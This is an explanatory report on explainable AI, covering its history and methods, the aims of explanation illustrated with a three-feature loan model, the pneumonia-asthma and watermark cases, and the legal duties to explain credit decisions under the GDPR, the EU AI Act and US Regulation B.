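# Explainable AI: the aims of explanation, the cost in accuracy, and the case for logic

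## What is explainable AI?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on how to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable. The explanations are meant for the engineers who build a model, the staff who act on its results, the regulators who check it and the people its decisions affect. Some researchers design models that a person can read from start to finish. Others leave the model as it is and write a second program that probes it from outside to work out, for instance, which facts about a loan applicant led to a refusal.

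A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples, whereas a conventional program consists of rules that a programmer wrote. The model's input variables, such as income or credit history, are called features. A classifier is a model that outputs a category, such as "approve" or "refuse". An instance is one input together with the model's prediction for it, such as an applicant's details and the decision on her application.

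### A loan model small enough to print

A lender's classifier might use three yes/no features: stable income (x1), good credit history (x2) and collateral (x3), which is property the lender can seize if the borrower stops paying. Each feature is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The model approves an application if and only if x1 AND (x2 OR x3) is true, so the applicant needs a stable income and at least one of the other two. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible combinations of features, and the model approves three of them.

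| Stable income (x1) | Good credit history (x2) | Collateral (x3) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The applicant in the top row, (0,0,0), has no income, credit history or collateral, and the model refuses her. Even this unsurprising refusal is slightly awkward to explain, because no single missing item accounts for it. If she had only one of the three, the model would still refuse her.

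Many real classifiers compute a probability before they reach a decision, which makes their similarity to this table harder to see. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes a university-admissions model with four yes/no features: work experience, first-time applicant, entrance exam passed, and grades good enough. The sixteen possible candidates have probabilities of admission between 0.0002 and 0.9971, and the university admits the six with a probability of 0.50 or above. The cut-off turns the model's output into a yes/no function of the features, which Shih and colleagues call the classifier's decision function. This function is the same however the model calculates its probabilities.

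So every classifier of this kind has a table like the lender's. With 30 yes/no features, the table has more than a billion rows, which is too many for a person to read.

### Readable models and black boxes

Four kinds of model come up often in explainable AI. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A decision tree is a series of questions about the features, where each answer leads to another question or a final decision. An ensemble of trees combines the outputs of many decision trees, for example by majority vote. A neural network consists of layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing any negative result with zero.

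Each of these models can reproduce the loan table exactly. The linear model approves when 2·x1 + x2 + x3 is at least 3. The tree checks income first and refuses if there is none. Otherwise it checks credit history, and if there is none, it checks collateral. An ensemble could consist of three trees and approve a loan when at least two of them vote for it. One tree would approve applicants with income and credit history, one those with income and collateral, and one anyone with income. A neural network needs only one unit, which computes 2·x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 and replaces a negative result with zero. The lender approves if the output is positive.

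The decisions are identical in all four cases, but a person can follow the tree at a glance and has to think about the vote. A model is interpretable if its form is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches a prediction. Such a model may need no further explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

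Even a simple type of model can be hard to interpret if it is too large. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, count linear models and decision trees as interpretable, but say that a linear model with hundreds of features, or a very deep tree, hardly qualifies. Interpretability also depends on the reader. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities, where a layperson would prefer a short list of weighted features. Even a short list can be misleading when two features move together, as income and credit history plausibly do, because the weight on either one is then a poor guide to what that feature contributes. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) discuss this problem in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

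A black box is a model whose computation is too complex for a person to follow, or is kept secret. A neural network with millions of weights is opaque even to the engineers who trained it. A lender's formula may be simple, but applicants can't follow it while the lender keeps it secret.

Complex black boxes are usually given a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without altering the model. Mumuni and Mumuni put most XAI techniques in this group. Such explanations are either local, accounting for one prediction, or global, accounting for the whole model. The two can differ even in the lender's model, which has only eight rows. An accurate global explanation of that model has to include collateral, because an applicant with an income and no credit history gets the loan only with collateral. But an accurate local explanation of the approval of an applicant with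 an income and a good credit history would leave collateral out, because it makes no difference in her case.

The technical term for an explanation's honesty is faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing models, argues that the two should be kept separate. Suppose engineers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote, and attach it to a classifier. The generator's sentences will sound right because the training rewarded that, but nothing ties them to the classifier's computation. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

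The refused applicant could easily receive an explanation like that. The lender might write that it turned her down because she lacks a good credit history. This is the sort of reason lenders give, and she really does lack one. She would naturally conclude that a good credit history would have got her the loan, but the table shows that an applicant like her with a good credit history, (0,1,0), is also refused.

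Checking the letter took a few seconds because the whole model fits on the page. Nobody can do this directly with a large model, so researchers use indirect tests of faithfulness. These tests rest on different assumptions, so their results can vary across tasks and models, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes.

### How the field formed

Fitting readable models to data is an old practice. Molnar and colleagues recount that Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet were using linear regression early in the nineteenth century. Statisticians since then have mostly kept their models simple on purpose.

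Early artificial intelligence was readable for another reason: people wrote the rules by hand. These systems reached conclusions through logical steps over symbols and could print the steps afterwards. MYCIN, a medical prototype of the 1970s, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Hand-written systems turned out to be expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Gunning and Aha add in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the printed steps did not satisfy users either, because summarizing a system's inner workings was not enough to give them an explanation they could use.

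Learned models took over because they predicted better, but they had no list of human-written rules to print. Work on making them understandable drew little attention for years, though one landmark from that period was the measure of feature importance built into random forests, a popular type of tree ensemble. The work grew very fast after deep neural networks began winning image-recognition contests. Molnar and colleagues date the start of this growth to around 2015, based on web searches and published papers.

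The name owes much to DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals, described the problem of explainability as "to some extent, the result of AI's success". The agency wanted models that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Its typical user was an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to follow up a recommendation from a data-mining system. The call suggested that researchers might alter deep networks to learn more explainable features, develop better interpretable models, or treat a finished model as a black box and experiment on it to infer an approximate model that people can read. The four-year programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams building systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation.

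DARPA's example of experimenting on a black box was LIME, then a brand new method, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. It explains a single prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour close to that instance. In one of their demonstrations, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME's explanations showed a flaw that could not be seen from the accuracy figure alone. For a sample message, the list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

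SHAP followed in 2017. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a model's output by giving each feature a number, with the numbers adding up to approximately that output. This kind of explanation is called a feature attribution. They proposed computing the numbers as Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors by a rule from game theory. Exact Shapley values are hard to compute, so SHAP usually approximates them.

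Other researchers started from logic. Shih and colleagues represented a classifier as a yes/no function, which let them find exactly which of an applicant's features, once fixed, guarantee the decision whatever the values of the others. Their method covered one family of probabilistic models. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019, extended this approach to any model that can be written as a set of constraints, including neural networks. A solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints can all hold at once, then checks that the explanation guarantees the prediction. Ignatiev and colleagues objected that most earlier methods for models such as neural networks were heuristic and came with no guarantee of quality.

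### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

Researchers have never agreed on whether "explainable" and "interpretable" mean the same thing. Mumuni and Mumuni explicitly use them interchangeably. In *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Garouani, Mothe and colleagues distinguish the two. They say that explainable AI gives the reason for a choice without the procedure, while interpretable AI gives the procedure without justifying its criteria. Ribeiro and colleagues apply "interpretable" to explanations as well as to models. Of the fifteen practitioners interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven treated the words as synonyms and the rest did not.

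The uncertainty extends beyond terminology. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for firmer foundations, argues that researchers still lack a consensus on what an explanation is. In the survey it reports, 23.5% of respondents had not known which explanation method to choose, and 24 mentions of feature-attribution methods covered 16 different methods.

In this report, "explainable AI" means the whole field. A model is "interpretable" only if its form lets a person follow it. An "explanation" is any account of a prediction or a model, whether it is read directly from the model or computed afterwards.

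### Where researchers disagree

People have long disagreed about what explanations are for. DARPA wanted users to trust a system appropriately. Shih and colleagues were concerned with blame and legal responsibility, and the refused applicant presumably wants to know how to get a loan. It isn't obvious that one explanation could serve all of these purposes, or that anyone has checked.

Researchers also disagree about whether explainability reduces accuracy. DARPA assumed an "inherent tension" between explainability and predictive accuracy, which Gunning and Aha illustrate with a chart they call "notional" because it isn't based on measurements. Garouani and colleagues report that other researchers consider the trade-off uncommon in practice. If they are right, much of the effort spent explaining black boxes could have gone into building explainable models instead.

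Researchers also disagree about whether explanations should rest on logic or statistics. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview from within the logical programme, classes the rival methods as "non-rigorous" and credits logic with exposing misconceptions in them. A guarantee is worth having when the alternative is a letter like the one about the credit history. It is less clear whether solvers can deliver guarantees for models of the size that people use, and whether an applicant would learn anything from the guaranteed explanations that a good statistical method could not provide.

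## What is an explanation supposed to achieve?

When a lender's model refuses an applicant who has no stable income, credit history or collateral, several people may want to know why. The applicant wants the money, and the loan officer has to decide whether to let the refusal stand. The engineer who trained the model worries that it has learned something silly, and an auditor worries that it treats groups of applicants unfairly.

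Researchers have often grouped all of these concerns under the word "interpretability." Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reviewed the literature and found that people who called for interpretability wanted quite different things: trust in the model, clues about causes in the world, confidence that the model would still work when conditions changed, useful information for a human decision-maker, or fairness. Lipton argues that all of these aims involve a gap between what a model is trained to do, which is make few errors on past data, and what people care about once it is in use. An employer wants a hiring model to be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, but lawfulness is hard to express as a number for a computer to maximize. Calling a model "interpretable" therefore means little without specifying the sense.

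Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this kind of gap incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. An engineer can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position, but a lender who wants a fair model can't list in advance every way it might be unfair. Explanations help people notice the ones the lender missed. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider explanations unnecessary when mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the system works, as with machines that sort mail by postal code.

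### What the officer, the applicant and the auditor need

The loan officer needs to know when to rely on the model and when to override it. Suppose she accepts all 100 of its recommendations, and 90 are right. Her decisions are 90% accurate and a questionnaire might show that she trusts the system, but she has caught none of its ten mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore separate trust from appropriate reliance, which is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A test of appropriate reliance has to count both the wrong recommendations she accepts (over-reliance) and the right ones she rejects (under-reliance). An explanation can succeed by making her distrust a bad model. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, similarly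 argue that readable models let people decide whether to trust them, and may well lead to distrust.

The officer would benefit from knowing how many errors in the file it would take to change this refusal. The missing income is enough for a refusal, and so are the missing credit history and collateral together, so two entries would have to be wrong. She should also know what the model leaves out. A signed contract for a job that starts next month is not one of the three features, but it might be a good reason to override the refusal.

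The applicant needs either grounds to contest the decision or a way to change it. Lipton suggests that a contestable explanation must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and that there must be a way to revise the decision if they are. She can use payslips to disprove "Our records show no stable income", but "Your overall profile does not meet our criteria" gives her nothing to check. Wrong data entries are a real problem. COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending, can require more than 130 variables, and typing errors can change its output, according to Rudin and colleagues.

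If the file is correct, she needs to know what to change, and the change has to be one she can make. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe methods that rule out advice to alter fixed attributes such as race. The test is simple in principle: she follows the advice, applies again, and the model approves her or it doesn't. A useful letter would tell her to get a stable income and either a good credit history or collateral. The letter that blamed only her credit history fails this test. (Whether the law entitles her to a better one is a separate matter.)

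An auditor learns very little from one refusal. She needs the whole rule, which shows that the model refuses all four combinations without a stable income, even the one with both a good credit history and collateral. If seasonal workers rarely have what the lender counts as a stable income, the model will refuse most of them, even though seasonal work is not one of its features. To check whether this happens, she also needs to know how many seasonal workers fall into each row of the table, which she cannot learn from an explanation of the model alone. She can test an account of the model by using it to predict the decisions for particular groups, then comparing the predictions with the actual decisions.

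### Two faults that accuracy figures missed

Developers need explanations that reveal errors, preferably before those errors harm anyone. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had a 0.86 chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability.

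The team was also testing a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but when asked about the rule, they said it probably reflected a true pattern in the data, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which was so effective that fewer of them died. The data didn't include this reason for the lower death rate, so a hospital that followed the pattern would have sent asthmatics home.

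No accuracy test on the same records could have caught this, because the asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk was right. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. The team could have repaired the networks, for instance by removing asthma from the features and retraining, but rejected them because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, the networks might have underestimated their risk too. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but had a visible weight for asthma that a person could change.

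Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible but still readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. Whether these terms are errors depends on how the model is used. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under existing care, but said it needed repair before anyone used it to decide on treatment.

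The asthma problem came to light because the model was readable; in the other case, researchers used a post hoc explanation. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind called a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the test images. The researchers traced each output back to the pixels and drew heatmaps of the parts that contributed most. For horse photographs, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's was concentrated on the bottom left corner, where a small tag named the source of the picture.

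About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The organizers had collected the images automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright watermark. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that the organizers and contestants overlooked the problem for years. A heatmap alone would only have raised a suspicion, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse images sharply weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly changed the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

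Looking through heatmaps one at a time is slow, and people miss things. Lapuschkin and colleagues also used a computer to group the heatmaps by similarity, which revealed a fault in the neural network that they had missed by eye. The network recognized aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the images, which was there only because the input had to be square. A developer therefore needs many local explanations and a way to sort them.

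### What people ask for when they ask why

Heatmaps and curves can be enough for developers but not for most applicants. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) complained that researchers were relying on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, although people who build models are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. He drew four main findings from a survey of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

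People ask contrastive questions, about why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. In his example, a program sorts pictures of small animals. To explain why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle", it only has to mention the eight legs, since beetles have six. A complete answer would cover the eyes, wings and stinger as well. People expect an explanation to select one or two causes, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. Explaining is also social, so a good explanation depends on what the listener already believes.

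The choice of foil can change the right answer even in the loan model. Suppose the refused applicant has a neighbour who got the loan with a stable income and collateral but no credit history. If the applicant asks "Why her and not me?", the answer is "income and collateral". Credit history is left out because neither of them has it. If the neighbour had a credit history instead of collateral, the answer would be "income and credit history". Both answers are true of the same refusal, so a lender who doesn't know which comparison the applicant has in mind may give an accurate explanation that doesn't answer the applicant's question.

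Philosophers dispute whether every why-question has a foil. Some of those Miller cites think that people often ask plain questions out of curiosity and contrastive ones when something surprises them. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) records similar doubts but still recommends contrastive explanations for people affected by a decision, partly because explaining one case is easier than explaining the whole model. The findings probably apply well to a refused applicant, who is surprised and wants to understand one case. They are a weaker guide for the auditor, who is looking for general patterns, because Miller deliberately concentrated on everyday explanations of particular events.

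### Three ways to test an explanation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels by how close they come to real use. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which the intended users do their real job with the explanations. A lender could give loan officers real applications and measure whether officers who see explanations catch more of the model's mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such a study to include human-written explanations as a baseline.

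Human-grounded evaluation replaces the job with a simpler task that laypeople can do. They might read an explanation and predict the model's output for a given input, or say what would have to change to get a different output. This would have exposed the misleading letter about credit history with little effort, because readers would have named a change that doesn't get her the loan.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers try to improve a measurable proxy for an explanation's quality, such as the number of features it contains, without testing the explanation on people. This is fast, but the result is meaningful only if earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks what they can do with an explanation. For example, the misleading letter would score very well on the number of features because it mentions only one.

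### Where the aims conflict

Shorter explanations leave more out. The loan rule fits in a sentence, but the readable pneumonia model has 56 terms, too many to go through with a patient. Omissions can hurt the listener even when everything she is told is true. If a lender tells an applicant to get an income and a good credit history, that advice works, but an applicant who owns a car outright may already be able to qualify sooner by using it as collateral.

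Persuasiveness can conflict with faithfulness. Miller notes that the explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand, and he says a more convincing but less likely explanation may sometimes be better if it leads people to act in some positive way. Lipton is more worried that developers who tune explanations until people are satisfied may unintentionally produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to virtues such as "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Lipton's position is stronger when people use explanations to contest decisions, because an applicant who is convinced by a false reason will contest the wrong thing or give up.

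Disclosure can also make a model less accurate. Lipton describes how people improve their US credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which lowers their debt ratio without making them any more able to repay. If enough people do this, the score becomes worse at predicting repayment. The danger depends on which feature people change. An applicant who responds to an explanation by finding a steady job is presumably more likely to repay, so the lender loses nothing by telling her. Trade secrets are another obstacle, but mostly to publishing the formula. A lender could show an auditor the whole formula in confidence and give applicants only the part that concerns them.

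### Is tested accuracy enough?

Some writers on medical ethics think that the demand for explanations is dangerous. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century, and lithium for decades, without knowing how either drug worked, because patients got better. Some convincing explanations also did harm. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed a theory about recurrence that trials later showed to be false. These writers argue that if medical knowledge of causes is this patchy, hospitals should judge a system by how often it is right compared with the alternatives. On this view, preferring a less accurate model because people can understand it, which critics have called a "lethal prejudice", will harm some patients.

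Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability in their reply, *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. In an earlier draft of the paper, they argue that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This preference matters if doctors would leave the black box unused, because patients would then not benefit from its accuracy. But it is not evidence that patients do better with the interpretable system.

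The asthma case seems a stronger reply. The neural network did better in tests on past patients, and its fault would have stayed hidden until hospitals acted on its predictions. Someone who puts testing first can fairly answer that past records are a poor test and that a clinical trial is the proper one. But the team was planning such a trial, and the mistake would have come to light through asthmatic patients who were sent home. Reading the model was a precaution taken before the trial. It also had a drawback, because nobody knows how many patients a repaired network would have sorted better than the simpler model did.

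So much depends on how closely the test resembles actual use, and on whether a person checks the output. Blackman (2025) reviews both sides of the medical debate and finds the case against black boxes that act on their own compelling, but doesn't think it extends to every medical tool that lacks an explanation. The loan applicant is in a different position from the patient, because accuracy is an average over many people. A lender whose model is right 99% of the time may still have refused her because of a mistake in her file, and knowing the model's accuracy doesn't help her find that mistake.

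## What explanations does the law require?

In the European Union, the refused applicant's main claim to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the law on personal data that has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. A lender that relies on contract or consent must at least let her ask for a human to step in, give her side and contest the decision.

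Article 22 doesn't mention explanations. Article 15(1)(h) comes closer, entitling her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions from the controller, the organization responsible for processing her data. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't bind anyone by themselves.

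Lawyers therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that it didn't, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*. Legislators had considered putting the right into the binding text but left it in the preamble. Article 15 also repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14, which cover what controllers must tell people around the time they obtain the data, usually before there is a decision to explain. On this reading, the applicant could find out how the system works in general but not why it refused her.

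Selbst and Powles (2017) replied, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her rights. They also doubted that general and individual explanations are so easy to separate, since someone who fully understands a system can work out why it made a particular decision. This is true of the three-feature loan model, where the rule and the applicant's entries are enough to derive the refusal. Their argument is less helpful for a large neural network, because any general description short enough to read will leave many individual outputs unexplained.

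### The ten-euro phone contract

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), largely settled the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer, known in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

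CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. It had already told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this did not enable her to understand how the company had arrived at her score. CK had won, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had sent her nothing new. She sued, and in 2022 a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company owed her.

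There were strong signs that the information she did have was wrong, because it gave her a very good credit standing, whereas the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the personal data the company had used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

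The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process worked and its result. Even if the process is complex, the company has to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used. An algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, so the formula on the expert's list would have been inadequate by itself.

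The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far the result would have changed if the data had been different. This is close to what researchers call a counterfactual explanation, which gives a changed input for which the model would have produced a different decision. If the actual assessment differed from the favourable one CK had seen, the company would also have to explain the difference.

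Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU ruled this out. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. A scoring company may therefore still be able to keep its formula from applicants.

The duty extends to scoring companies even when another business makes the final decision. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. An applicant might therefore have a claim against the company that scored her even if the lender's staff signed every refusal by hand. Soon after the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment,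 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the financial services trade body to alert its members to the duty.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The amendment would reword the article as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. A company could then treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. People would keep the right to contest the result. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that only the AI part of the package had become law by July 2026.

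### Two duties in the AI Act, and their dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds two duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Many of these systems serve sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and assessing people's creditworthiness.

Article 13, reproduced with its new dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system's supplier to make its operation transparent enough for the lender, as the "deployer", to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The article requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", so it doesn't obviously rule out a black box with a good post hoc explanation.

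Article 86 lets an applicant ask a lender to explain the role an Annex III system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. She has this right if the lender based the decision on the system's output and the decision seriously affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, but the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, Article 86 will probably matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the model's help. *The right to obtain an explanation of the decision-making procedure* (2025), an article in a Polish law journal, still treats the boundary between Article 86 and the GDPR as unresolved.

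Both duties were due to apply to lenders' systems from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed many of the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so it applies to Article 13, which is in Section 2.

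Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amending law changes neither its wording nor its date. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, marks no amendment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date also stayed the same. Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, so a lender may have to explain a model's role sixteen months before the model's supplier has to make it interpretable to the lender.

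It is less clear whether applicants can rely on Article 86 yet. It covers "high-risk" systems listed in Annex III, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act, so a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which includes credit scoring.

A longer-lasting difficulty may come from Article 111(2). As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design later changes significantly. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* points out that "operators" include deployers. Read literally, the provision would let a private lender keep using an old, unchanged model without ever owing an explanation under Article 86. (Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case.)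 That would be a strange result for a right that belongs to the applicant, and courts may well read the provision more narrowly. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC insists that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Lenders in the United States have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. Citing internal policy or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying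 score isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

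For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, and allows others that give substantially similar results. One of the two is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. The loan model can be written as a scoring system that gives two points for income and one each for credit history and collateral, with a pass mark of three. If half of those who score exactly three have a good credit history and the other half have collateral, their averages are 2 points for income, 0.5 for credit history and 0.5 for collateral. The refused applicant has no points, so she falls furthest short on income. A notice that gives income as the principal reason seems fair, but if she finds a steady job and changes nothing else, she will score only two points and be refused again.

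The other way is to compare her with all applicants, which can put the reasons in a different order. If 80% of applicants have a good credit history and only 30% have a stable income, the averages are 0.8 points for credit history and 0.6 for income, so credit history comes first. The misleading letter that blamed only her credit history would have given the top reason under an officially accepted method, but it might still have omitted a principal reason by leaving out income.

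The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In May 2022 it stated that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding the model is no defence. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders relying on them must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. In September 2023 the Bureau added that lenders can't just tick the nearest item on its sample form. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

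Circulars only set out how the Bureau interprets existing law, and it can withdraw them without asking Congress. If it did, lenders would still have to give applicants specific and accurate reasons under the Act and Regulation B. The warning about post hoc explanations could be lost more easily, because neither the Act nor the regulation mentions such explanations.

### Which explanations would satisfy these duties?

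Under the GDPR, a lender could tell the refused applicant that its model used three facts about her, and that it approves only people who have a stable income and either a good credit history or collateral. It could add that she would have got the loan with a stable income and collateral. This tells her which data the lender used, the principle it applied, and what would have changed the result. If the model is a black box, the lender can't state the rule so briefly, and a counterfactual may be the best it can offer. A counterfactual may not always be enough, since the CJEU said only that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of that kind.

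A feature attribution looks weaker under the GDPR. "Equal weighting" is in effect an attribution with the same number for every feature, and it did not help CK understand her score. Attributions fit American notices much better, because Regulation B requires a short list of the main factors, not an account of what would have changed the decision.

Under Article 86, if a loan officer made the final decision, the applicant should learn what part the model played in it, for instance whether the officer checked the file or followed the recommendation automatically. An explanation of the model cannot supply this on its own, so the lender has to get it from its own procedures. Under Article 13, the officer needs a general account of how the model behaves, so that she can interpret future recommendations as well as the last one.

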